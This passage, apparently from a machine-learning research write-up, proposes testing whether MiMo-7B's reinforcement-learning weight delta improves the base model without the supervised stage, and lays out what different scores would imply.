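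MiMo-7B would be a good model for a direct test, because its base, supervised and final versions all exist, as does a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. If the second stage's gain doesn't depend on the first, θ0 + Δ2 should score about 13%, the base score plus 3.5 points. A score near 10% with fluent text would suggest that the gain needs the supervised delta. A score close to 50% would mean that adding the small second-stage delta improves the base about as much as training it directly with reinforcement learning. The ordinary comparison of checkpoints would have credited most of that improvement to supervised fine-tuning.
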